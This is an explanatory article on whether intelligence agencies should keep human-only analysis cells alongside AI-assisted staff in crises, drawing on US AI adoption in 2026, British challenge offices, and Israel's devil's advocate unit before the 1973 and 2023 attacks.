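# AI-free analysis channels and human-only red cells in crisis decision-making

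## What an AI-free analysis channel is and why one might be kept

An AI-free analysis channel is a group of analysts who reach and report their judgements without AI models while their colleagues use them. The idea concerns intelligence agencies and military staffs, whose analysts increasingly use language models, which are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to requests. It matters most in a crisis, when a government has hours or days to decide how to answer a missile deployment or a massing army, most of its staff have worked with the same few models, and someone wants to know what people would have concluded without them.

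### How intelligence reaches a leader

A president cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meeting. Leaders therefore delegate "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service, as a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pseudonym Martin puts it in *AI and Expertise*. American agencies have organised that work as a cycle for more than 80 years. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, lists the stages as collection, processing, analysis and dissemination.

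Suppose a government suspects its neighbour of preparing an attack. Satellites photograph the border, a listening station records radio traffic, and a case officer meets a source in the defence ministry. Little of this is usable as it arrives, so the agency's staff and software translate, transcribe, filter, label and summarise it. Analysts then compare the reports, decide how far to trust each source, and form a judgement, perhaps that the troops are only exercising. They write this up as finished intelligence, an assessment for decision-makers. Other offices comment on the draft, and a briefer takes the result to the leader.

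In a crisis, coordination and review are often the slow steps in producing intelligence. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, an analyst may now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, check the sourcing or approve the product. Meanwhile, policymakers often make decisions before the next daily briefing.

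Other forms of AI entered this chain before language models. According to the same commentary, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so that analysts can find the relevant items among millions of intercepts. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies computer vision to military imagery. Language models are used at a later stage. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses them to summarise open sources such as news and social media, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. Some machine-made products now go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

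### Red teams, devil's advocates and automation bias

Most of the vocabulary of this subject comes from intelligence services' concern about groupthink, which long predates their concern about chatbots. Alternative analysis is the broad term for the formal practice of developing explanations or forecasts that compete with the main assessment. A red team is a group whose job is to challenge a plan or assessment, often by thinking as the adversary would, and a red cell is a small standing red team inside an intelligence or planning organisation. A devil's advocate is a person or unit ordered to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the counter-argument, while authentic dissent comes from someone who actually holds the contrary view.

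A red cell's job is to challenge the prevailing view, and it may use a language model to play the enemy throughout. An AI-free channel works without such models but has no duty to disagree. It may examine the evidence and reach the same conclusion as everyone else, and that agreement has some value if the group reached it independently. A human-only red cell is a small unit that challenges the prevailing view without using models.

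The newer worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence or judgement. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that language models encourage it by producing articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. The paper also cites a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from the spring of 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it covered, so the numbers are a poor guide to current error rates. The argument about automation bias does not depend on them, and it may get stronger as models improve, since people check a tool less when it is usually right.

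### What a human-only channel could be for

The most obvious purpose is to catch errors that the AI-assisted staff would miss. If a model summarises forty reports and drops the one that does not fit, an analyst who works from the summary has no reason to look further, but a colleague who read all forty might notice. To catch such errors, the human-only group has to work on the same question at the same time as the assisted staff. It can be worse than them on average and still be useful, as long as it makes its mistakes on different occasions.

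A human-only channel could also keep working if the models fail or are withdrawn. For example, after Anthropic declined early in 2026 to ease restrictions that kept its tools out of domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth labelled its products a "supply chain risk" and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The company went to court. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

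Officials have met this risk mainly with more vendors and tighter contracts. On 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon went from one to eight frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the directive on AI in national security, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. Spare vendors protect against a dispute with one company but are less help against a fault that takes down everything at once.

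A roughly similar fault occurred on 17 November, though AI had no part in it. Tucker and Toropin (2026) reported in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network, had gone offline after what the agency called routine maintenance. The agency said that its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. Three days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be fixed, and the director of national intelligence linked the outage to software patching. Analysts who use no AI but read their reports on such a network would lose access to them too. A fallback needs its own access to information and people who have stayed in practice.

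The remaining purpose is to give the leader a real disagreement to weigh. Ten analysts who consult the same model may submit ten versions of one view, which a leader could easily mistake for confirmation. A group that worked separately can supply real dissent if its members are willing to write what they think, but they may not be, and taking away language models would not remove a fear of retaliation. The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'* reports that, according to two former US officials and one current one, some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. Officials also said that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which pulls the agencies' views together, though a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's process.

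These purposes call for different units. A group meant to catch errors must work in parallel all the time. A fallback group could spend most days on other work as long as it trains. A group meant to provide dissent can probably be small, but its members need a way to reach the leader that their superiors cannot quietly block.

### How free of AI is AI-free

The loosest rule would keep models out of drafting. Analysts write their own text but may use a model to search, summarise or try out hypotheses. A stricter rule also keeps models out of the reasoning, so analysts read the reports and reach a judgement unaided, although a machine may have translated or selected what they read. The strictest rule allows no model at any stage, so people also do the translation, transcription, image labelling and filtering.

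Drafting and reasoning are hard to separate in practice. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency's planned AI "coworkers" would not do analysts' thinking for them but would help draft key judgements (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's standards. Yet deciding whether a key judgement should read "likely" or "almost certainly" is a large part of the analyst's job. A rule against AI drafting also doesn't keep AI out of the reasoning, since an analyst can ask a model what the evidence points to and type out the answer by hand without breaking the rule.

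How strict the rule must be depends on its purpose. Keeping models out of the reasoning stops analysts from deferring to a chatbot, but it doesn't protect against a bad machine translation, because both groups read the same wrong sentence. Only the strictest rule, which also excludes machine translation, helps with that. At the NSA's scale, it would mean finding linguists for more than 90 languages or giving up most of the material.

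It is also unclear how far upstream an AI-free channel must exclude AI. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Classification governs who may open a document, so such software could affect what an analyst sees even if no model processes the text. Ellis expects AI coworkers in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). An AI-free analyst would then need a separate platform, or at least a way to turn the AI off.

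### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force and set up seven priority projects. One develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels. He directed the department's AI office to arrange with vendors that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

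Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute to it a one-month deadline for fielding new models, but its public text contains none. Trump wrote in the memorandum that the most advanced models should be broadly available to national security staff "without delay", and he gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to review their procurement so that they can quickly take on new models from several vendors. The other deadlines, of 90 or 120 days, cover matters such as policies, training and testing methods. A classified annex was also due within 90 days, so there may be a fielding deadline that isn't public. The public text defines "AI incident response" as covering preparation for and recovery from AI failures, but the term appears nowhere else in it.

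The department has fallen behind on some of the orders. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations of the priority projects within six months, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that date and had said nothing about the projects' status. Other work has progressed, and on 31 August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's approval was for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

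Ellis said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor described that report as written without human involvement, but SCSP, the think tank that hosted his speech, called it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Ellis also said that officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. On 30 June his director, John Ratcliffe, spoke of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" and said it could not wait for a risk-free approach, adding that "only people can decide which path to follow" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). Collins (2026) reported in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that the NSA planned to begin a reorganisation in October that includes a mission centre for AI, with full operation in January 2027.

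Newer American documents may say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In September Trump ordered agencies to make this change in official papers, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*.

Neither the January strategy nor the public text of NSPM-11 provides for analysts who work without AI, and the strategy makes it harder to train them. Hegseth wrote that exercises which "do not meaningfully incorporate AI" will go to the department's cost assessors for "resourcing adjustment", so a human-only exercise now has to justify its budget in a way that an AI-assisted one does not. The argument for such a policy is that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it, as David Elsen, an intelligence officer at US Indo-Pacific Command, told the April summit, and that a commander who expects to fight at machine speed has reason to rehearse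 at that speed.

### Independence, cost and influence

Whether a human-only channel is worth that trouble depends first on how independent its errors are from those of the AI-assisted staff. Suppose the assisted staff misjudge one case in ten and the human-only group misjudges two in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about two cases in a hundred. If the human-only group is wrong whenever the assisted staff are, both will be wrong in ten cases in a hundred, and the second group will have caught none of the staff's errors. Real pairs of teams fall somewhere in between. Shared sources, training and assumptions about what the enemy would never do make them more likely to err together, whether or not either team uses AI.

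Analysts working without AI read less and write more slowly, which matters most in the very crises that motivate an AI-free channel. Every good linguist or regional expert assigned to the channel is also one fewer for the main staff.

Influence is the hardest of the three to design for. A channel can be independent and affordable and still change no decision, because nobody passes its work up or because the leader reads it and prefers the other assessment. It could even do harm, since a leader with two assessments can choose the one that supports what he already meant to do.

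## Proposals for human-only analysis and the rival proposal of mixed teams

Hardly anyone has proposed a separate AI-free channel for analyzing live questions. As of October 2026, no intelligence agency, armed force or legislature appears to have adopted one, though a classified arrangement could exist. Apparent calls for human-only analysis usually concern training, or rules for analysts who still use AI. Proposals for red teams that combine humans and models are generally more detailed.

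### Calls to practise without AI

The closest thing to an explicit AI-free period is a classroom exercise, and no leader would see the assessments it produces. DGI's *The Possible Cost of GEOINT Analysts Using LLMs*, a conference organiser's blog post about geospatial intelligence (the analysis of imagery and maps), recommends that trainees recall and produce difficult assessments without a language model. The aim is to strengthen their long-term memory and their mental picture of the subject. Other exercises on the same list have trainees criticise a model's output.

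Delaporte's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) proposes something closer to a fallback. She wants forces to learn both to exploit AI and to operate without it, partly through exercises in degraded environments, where units lose networks or equipment they normally have. Such exercises would not give a commander a second opinion when systems are working normally.

David Guthrie, writing on an Australian Army website in 2026, treats independent thinking as a kind of force protection, the military term for keeping troops and equipment from harm. He worries less about AI malfunctioning than about staff who stop working through problems themselves and become "validators rather than thinkers". He wants officers to test assumptions and look for evidence against their own views, and he is happy for them to use AI in doing so.

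*AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a Just Security essay by a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense, argues that policymakers should decide where AI should play no role and which skills they can accept losing. It counts critical thinking among the skills to protect. The essay relies partly on a study in which office workers who used generative AI shifted their effort from gathering and analysing information to checking the tool's output. The researchers warned that people who hand over low-stakes work lose the practice they need for the rest. If they are right, an AI-free group that assembled only for crises would be out of practice. It would have to work on routine questions too, which would make it more expensive.

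### Rules for analysts who keep their models

Others would let every analyst use AI, but under rules. Agencies would mandate devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and other mechanisms for dissent. Analysts would combine several models with human judgement so that the tools don't push everyone towards the same answer. They would also mark which parts of an assessment came from AI and record their prompts. When an AI-derived judgement led to a mistake, reviewers would trace how it happened.

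The argument behind these rules is that language models differ from earlier analytic tools. A better satellite gave analysts more to look at, but they still framed the question themselves. A model can generate the hypotheses and structure the argument before the analyst has formed a view, and can do so again at each later step. It may also steer people towards the most common interpretation and replace some of the discussions with a mentor through which junior analysts learn the job.

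This argument seems to support a stricter remedy than the rules provide. If the staff took their framing from a model at the start, a devil's advocate brought in after the draft is finished will probably attack its conclusions without questioning the framing. Someone who never saw the model's framing has a better chance of noticing it. Adding more models helps only to the extent that they make mistakes on different cases.

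Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for finished intelligence, already requires American analysts to evaluate differing hypotheses systematically. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, worked out what a generative tool would have to do to meet two of the directive's standards. If a surveillance team reported that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over, the tool would have to report those acts separately from the inference that he was trying to shake off pursuers. It would have to cite its grounds for the inference and revise it if a later report showed that someone else was driving. It would also have to offer a plausible alternative and say why that explanation is less persuasive.

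McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, thought that tools might well manage this. He wanted the directive updated to make clear that the human analyst is responsible for the judgement. His test also shows a weakness in requiring reports to include alternative hypotheses. A model can write a plausible one in seconds, so finding one in a report is no longer much evidence that anyone took it seriously.

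### British arrangements for challenge

Britain already has offices whose work includes disputing the official view, and one proposal is to have them scrutinise AI. These offices owe much to John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war, which criticised the government's flawed intelligence dossiers and its propensity for groupthink. The Ministry of Defence responded in 2018 with a handbook, *The Good Operation*. Under it, everyone may challenge a plan in the interest of a good decision, and planners should allow for this even under time pressure. The handbook recommends red teams, outside viewpoints and wargames, and includes guidance on how to pose a "reasonable challenge".

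In 2022 the ministry set up the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC). Net assessment means comparing one's own military power with an adversary's, considering economics, politics and technology as well as weapons. SONAC commissions work from outsiders, runs red teams and wargames to test assumptions, and has worked with the Foreign Office to develop a training pack on challenge. Defence Intelligence supplies information to rebut SONAC's reports.

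The proposal for AI is to build "challenge functions" of this sort into any institution that advises on the use of force, so that officials routinely question machine-generated recommendations. The proposal also includes AI training for decision-makers and audit trails of who worked on an assessment at each stage. The Alan Turing Institute made a similar, smaller-scale proposal in a 2024 report for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. It recommended offering leaders a short expert briefing just before any high-stakes meeting that relies on AI-enriched intelligence.

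Britain designed these arrangements to counter human groupthink, and they do not specify whether a challenger may use the same AI model as the staff being challenged. If both use the same model, both can miss the same error. Permission to challenge also does not show that people actually do so. A red team in an obscure part of the organization gets no hearing, and one too close to the planners may come to think as they do.

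### The case for mixed teams

One argument against human-only analysis is that good criticism takes a lot of work. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, a standard method, analysts list the rival explanations and check each against the reports, looking for evidence that contradicts it. Testing five hypotheses against 200 reports takes 1,000 judgements, or nearly 17 hours at a minute each. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article from May 2026, argues that AI tools can now run such tests at scale. A human-only red team would have to test only a sample of the reports or skip the exercise, and in a crisis it would probably skip it.

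AI may also leave people more time to think. Three members of a brigade staff in the US 101st Airborne Division described for the Modern War Institute, at West Point, how they used AI tools throughout their planning at a combat training centre. They produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each, which met the Army's rule that a headquarters leaves two thirds of the available time to the units below it. They say most brigade staffs are much slower under such pressure, and they saw the benefit as more time for the commander and staff to do conceptual work. They are describing their own staff, and an order finished on time can still rest on a bad assumption. But if they are right, taking AI away from a planning group could leave it with less human thought.

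David Bray's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, published by the Stimson Center and addressed to the incoming second Trump administration, is one of the fuller proposals for a hybrid team. Bray wanted a standing red team of people and AI systems to check every US technology policy, before its release, for ways adversaries could exploit it. For a draft export control, the AI would map supply chains and simulate foreign responses while human experts weighed the diplomatic consequences. Departments now review such drafts one after another, and Bray thinks a hybrid team could cut much of the back-and-forth by considering the whole problem at once.

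Bray argues that such a team could have predicted China's restrictions on gallium and germanium exports, which were a response to American controls on semiconductors. He may be right, but China's dominance in these minerals was well known, and people without AI might also have predicted the restrictions if assigned to try. Bray describes no trial of such a team. Export controls also take much longer to prepare than a crisis decision, so his argument about speed applies only partly to crises.

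The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published an early version of the argument that AI could counter groupthink. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked technology and regional experts to consider an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which a hypothetical AI assistant proposed military options. They concluded that such an assistant could challenge the preferred strategy, raise ideas that nobody had considered, and reduce the group's tendency to favor the first option raised. A model's output would also be free of the career concerns that can discourage human advisers from dissenting.

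The same workshop also gave reasons for doubt. The experts would not trust the system's recommendations until they knew how it worked, which took time. One compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh warned that a group with too much confidence in the system could converge on its view, especially under time pressure. Models have improved greatly since 2024, which makes their objections more useful but the models themselves harder for a junior official to contradict.

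Intelligence professionals have proposed other versions of the mixed team. *Emergent Intelligence* favours groups of human experts and AI systems, each with different skills, that come together on urgent or very complex problems. In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, three former intelligence officers, O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, propose managing a model as a case officer manages a human source, by questioning it in a disciplined way and being especially suspicious when its answers match what the questioner wants to hear. This advice is sensible and takes few resources to follow, but it helps only as long as busy analysts keep following it.

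Some writers would drop manual methods altogether. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* (July 2026) argues for AI-native analysis, in which handling sources and judging them become a single operation. It promises forecasts whose accuracy agencies could finally measure and improve. An article quoted in Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) calls for AI-based wargames to become the default in planning exercises at the US Army's staff college from the 2026–27 academic year. An AI-free channel would be hard to maintain under either proposal, because the first would leave no separate stage at which people could take over the evidence and the second would leave few officers who had planned anything by hand.

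### Why a person in the mixed team may not be enough

Supporters of mixed teams answer most objections by pointing to the human members. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk, and that whether the person can exercise judgement matters more. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes how AI can limit that judgement. As an AI system does more of the ranking and filtering before people engage, they keep the formal authority to decide but choose among the options it presents, with less time to reflect.

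The problem is worse for judgements that nobody can check at the time. *From Reliability to Fit*, which the US Army War College published in August 2026, contrasts software that identifies enemy vehicles with language models that help with intelligence analysis and planning. An operator can in principle check whether the object was a tank and have the software retrained if it wasn't. Staff may learn whether an adversary means to attack next week only when it is too late to matter. Without a record of past accuracy, a second judgement from people who reached it separately is one of the few checks available before the event.

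The best argument for an AI-free channel over a mixed red team is that it supplies a separate judgement. This is also a reason to have both, since a mixed team can search more evidence and produce more objections. A small agency may be able to afford only one.

If the leader has to wait for the human group, the decision can move no faster than the group does. If the group works in parallel and reports whatever it has by the deadline, it does not delay the decision, but the leader needs to know how much the group managed to read.

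### What a workable proposal must settle

A proposal for an AI-free cell has to specify who would staff it, what its members may read, when and to whom they report, and how anyone would know that they had kept AI out of their work.

In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026), a RAND researcher who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, thinks commands with continuous, high-stakes planning, such as European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, would benefit from permanent red teams. In Gerber's view, Africa Command or Space Command might need only outside reviews during big exercises or plan updates. AI-free cells could be allocated the same way. Trained people would be hard to find, since the Army closed its red-team school in 2021 and, according to *Maximize Your Returns*, its planning manual places qualified red-teamers mainly on the staffs of higher headquarters.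 Analysts rotated in from AI-assisted desks would keep the cell in touch with everyone else, but they would bring the models' framing with them. Permanent members would avoid that, though their careers might suffer.

The rule on reading material has to cover colleagues' drafts as well as machine-processed reports, because a cell that reads the main staff's AI-assisted assessment before writing its own has lost much of its independence. The rule conflicts with Directive 203, which requires analysis to draw on all available sources. If the cell refuses everything a machine has translated or filtered, it will probably fall short of that standard, and its reports would need an exemption or at least a plain statement of what its members left out.

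Timing matters for the same reason. If the leader meets his advisers at six in the evening, the cell could file a one-page judgement at three, before it sees the staff's assessment, and spend the remaining hours comparing the two and explaining where they differ. Filing first would record the cell's independent view and let the agency measure, over the years, how often both groups were wrong together. Gerber proposes that, outside a crisis, every review of a plan include a mandatory audit of its core assumptions. Forecasts could prompt extra reviews, for instance when a partner government began to look unstable.

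In 2013, Central Command's planners assumed that Afghan forces would hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would soon collapse. Gerber's red team challenged both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no order to plan for them, no incentive to complicate their work, and no obligation to show them to the decision-maker. The Afghan army collapsed in 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024. Gerber chose these examples as a former team member, so they are weak evidence of how often red teams are right, but they show how a warning can have no effect even when nobody suppresses it. She would require that findings reach the commander and that planners write down why they set them aside, much as Directive 203 already requires for alternatives in intelligence products.

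Compliance is the hardest of these to settle because the cell has to show that AI did not influence its analysis. Logs can record when an analyst on the main staff used a model and confirm that nobody in the cell opened one on the agency's network. They would miss a member who discussed the problem in general terms with a chatbot at home or picked up a model's argument from a colleague. Even in ordinary AI-assisted work, CIA analysts are still working out how to tell a machine's synthesis from human judgement, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. As a partial check, members of the cell could explain their reasoning aloud to a questioner who knows the evidence, as DGI advises for trainees. Someone who had borrowed the argument might struggle to say which report changed their mind, although a well-prepared analyst could probably pass.

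## Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit from 1973 to 2023

Israeli military intelligence has had a unit for contradicting its own analysts since 1974. The unit has most of what a human-only channel would need, including permanent staff, access to secret material and a route to the country's leaders. In September 2023 its head used that route to warn that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation with Israel, but the warnings appear to have changed nothing. Hamas attacked on 7 October, killing more than a thousand people and taking about 250 hostages.

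### The surprise attack of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Analysts at Aman, the military intelligence directorate, had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could neutralise the Israeli air force. In October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his military council that he would fight without waiting for more weapons, and sources for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, passed on a record of the meeting. Uri Bar-Joseph recounts in *Between Two Failures* (2025), a Hebrew comparison of 1973 and 2023, that Aman's chief and the head of its Egyptian branch still refused to accept that Egypt would attack without the aircraft it lacked.

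In April 1973, reliable sources reported that an attack was planned for mid-May. Egypt postponed it at Syria's request, and when May passed quietly, Aman became more confident in its theory. By early October, every kind of intelligence collection showed the Egyptian army preparing to cross the Suez Canal. Aman explained this as an exercise and later, when some of the signs no longer fitted an exercise, as a sign that Egypt feared an Israeli attack. An unambiguous warning arrived only at dawn on the day the war began.

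That November the government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, president of the Supreme Court. A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, recalls the commission's finding that the country's leaders had heard no assessment except Aman's. *The "Perfect Storm"* (2025), Yossi Kuperwasser's Hebrew chapter on the failure of 2023, lists four safeguards that followed. Kuperwasser once headed Aman's research division, which writes its assessments.

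One safeguard was a control department, which would check the quality of research and present the opposite assessment, above all on the risk of war. Research offices outside Aman, including those of the Mossad and the foreign ministry, would write their own estimates. Anyone in Aman who disagreed with its assessment had a duty to circulate a paper called a "different opinion". The rule came from the case of Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command whose superiors had ignored his warnings before the 1973 war. Analysts also drew up a list of enemy actions that obliged them to issue a warning even if an innocent explanation existed. Kuperwasser thinks all four safeguards had weakened by 2023.

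### How the control department works

Israelis usually call the department Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that the magazine Al Majalla translates as "the opposite turned out to be true". Its head reports to the chief of Aman, who also oversees the research division, so the department can criticise the analysts without their consent. But the chief, whose assessments the department challenges, can also promote its head, which the Jerusalem Post's contributor considers a basic flaw.

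The department's critics have probably also been junior to the people they criticised. In *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew history of the department, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) thank several of its former heads and staff by name. None ranks above colonel, while a brigadier general heads the research division. Tamir Hayman, who ran Aman from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the department a civilian body.

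According to Al Majalla, the department has access to the same intelligence as the research division. A contributor to The Jerusalem Post writes that in practice the department worked mainly from summaries and other processed material, because it stayed small while the collection units grew enormously. Both accounts can be true if the staff could open the raw reports but had no time to read them. An AI-free cell of a dozen people would also lack the time. In Israel, the analysts whom the department was meant to challenge did part of the filtering it depended on.

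The department could at least reach readers outside Aman. The officer who wrote its September 2023 notes said they went to decision-makers across the military and political leadership.

Whether such readers pay attention depends a good deal on personalities. In *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the department's history for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, Kobi Michael reports that Sternberg and his co-authors, who had access to internal Aman documents, found the department more effective when Aman's chief trusted its head. They also describe how confrontation weakens the department. Analysts come to resent it and stop including it in their discussions, and it then makes mistakes because it doesn't know what they have already considered. They recommend more dialogue with the analysts as a partial remedy.

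Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza argue that people cannot be relied on to find their own blind spots, so an intelligence service needs someone assigned to look for them. They would judge the department first by whether it forces the researchers to sharpen their case, and then by how often it is right. They acknowledge that many intelligence professionals, including heads of research bodies, doubt its value. Their book came out in March 2023 with the support of Aman's chief, Aharon Haliva.

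### The warnings of September 2023

Almost everything public about the department's warnings comes from Israel's Channel 12 television and from a letter written on 3 December 2023 by the department's head, an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) officer. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays both. The officer, whom the article does not name, had an obvious interest in showing that he had warned his superiors. But he gave exact dates and said that many people had received the notes, so a false account would have been easy to expose.

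By his account, he sent notes on 21 and 26 September. He made the same argument on the 26th at Aman's annual strategic assessment session and the next day at a weekly debate before Aman's chief.

The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The officer argued that it would soon launch a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. In the passages that Channel 12 quoted, he gave no date, place or method of attack. A commander could easily have read "confrontation" to mean another round of rocket fire, which Israel had dealt with many times.

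The published account contains no reply from his superiors, but there is better evidence about where Aman looked for a second opinion. About two weeks before the attack, Yaron Finkelman, who headed Southern Command, asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. According to Kuperwasser, Aman gave the job to the head of the research division's own Palestinian section, who concluded that Hamas did not want escalation and that the assessment should stand. If the officer's dates are right, the control department was arguing the opposite in writing that same week.

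### How far other evidence supports the account

Kuperwasser writes that it is unknown whether the department published a different view on Hamas's intentions, and that if it did, the view influenced nobody. His doubt deserves some weight because he knows the institution well and advised on the book about it. However, he does not discuss the officer's letter there and may not have known of it.

On 27 February 2025 the army released part of an internal investigation. The findings led a military official to speak of a "complete failure", Sasipornkarn (2025) reported in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*. According to the Center for Israel Education (2025), they included a lack of critical internal review of intelligence estimates. That could mean that the control department did not do its job, or that it did and the rest of Aman ignored it.

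In March 2025, an army committee under Sami Turgeman, a reserve general, began assessing the quality of the investigations, Israel National News reported. Bob's *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* reports that five of them need to be redone. The notes of 21 and 26 September would show how strongly the officer put his case, but until Aman or someone else releases them, his own account is the main evidence.

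### Why the warnings failed

One explanation is that the officer had an argument about Hamas's motives but no evidence of an operation, while other people did have such evidence. In 2018 and 2022 Aman obtained versions of a Hamas plan for a mass attack, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". Its officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. On 12 September 2023 Hamas rehearsed its attack in a large exercise that it normally held in December. A week later the army's Gaza Division circulated a memo warning of a massive raid in which Hamas would seize at least 200 hostages, according to JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan*.

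Specific evidence did not persuade senior officers either. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes how a sergeant in Unit 8200, Aman's signals-intelligence arm, found that Hamas was practising the plan. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Shortly before the attack, she e-mailed the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers to say that the plan no longer existed only on paper.

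Her warnings went to a limited list of readers. Kuperwasser thinks a formal "different opinion" would have reached higher ranks and obliged them to respond, but nobody filed one. The head of the control department could reach senior readers but, as far as the public record shows, did not have the sergeant's details. A department with time to read raw reports might have found those details and passed them on, which is probably the best argument for giving such a unit more people.

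Another explanation is that senior officers had learned to discount the department. A commentary in Al Majalla argues that a unit that always contradicts a good intelligence service is bound to be wrong most of the time, and that people had stopped listening. Suppose the main assessment is right in 95 cases out of 100. A unit that argues the opposite every time will be wrong 95 times, so a busy general would sensibly ignore it. If the unit objects only when its members actually disagree, perhaps in ten cases, and catches three of the five errors, 30% of its warnings are correct and each one deserves attention.

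Kuperwasser also says the department's messages lost weight partly because readers understood that it did not necessarily hold the opposite view it presented. In September 2023 the officer seems to have believed what he wrote, so his dissent was probably authentic rather than assigned, two kinds that experimenters have compared, but his readers could not easily tell. This explanation rests on the opinions of people who know the institution, and neither Kuperwasser nor Al Majalla counts how often the department was right.

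The belief that Israel had deterred Hamas may have been too strong for any critic to change. After an 11-day war in May 2021, senior officers concluded that Hamas had suffered too much to want another. In September 2022 Haliva said publicly that Gaza would stay quiet for at least five years. Bar-Joseph argues that the belief also persisted because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted Hamas to keep ruling Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority, and because the intelligence services were confident that they would detect any preparations for an attack in time.

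Agranat's commission had wanted several agencies so that one would catch another's mistakes, but having several did not help in 2023. At least five bodies had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, including the intelligence staffs of the Gaza Division and Southern Command and two parts of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. Kuperwasser writes that they used similar information and methods and all failed together. A Mossad paper written two weeks before the attack also judged that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not want a military confrontation, Israel National News reported, citing Channel 12.

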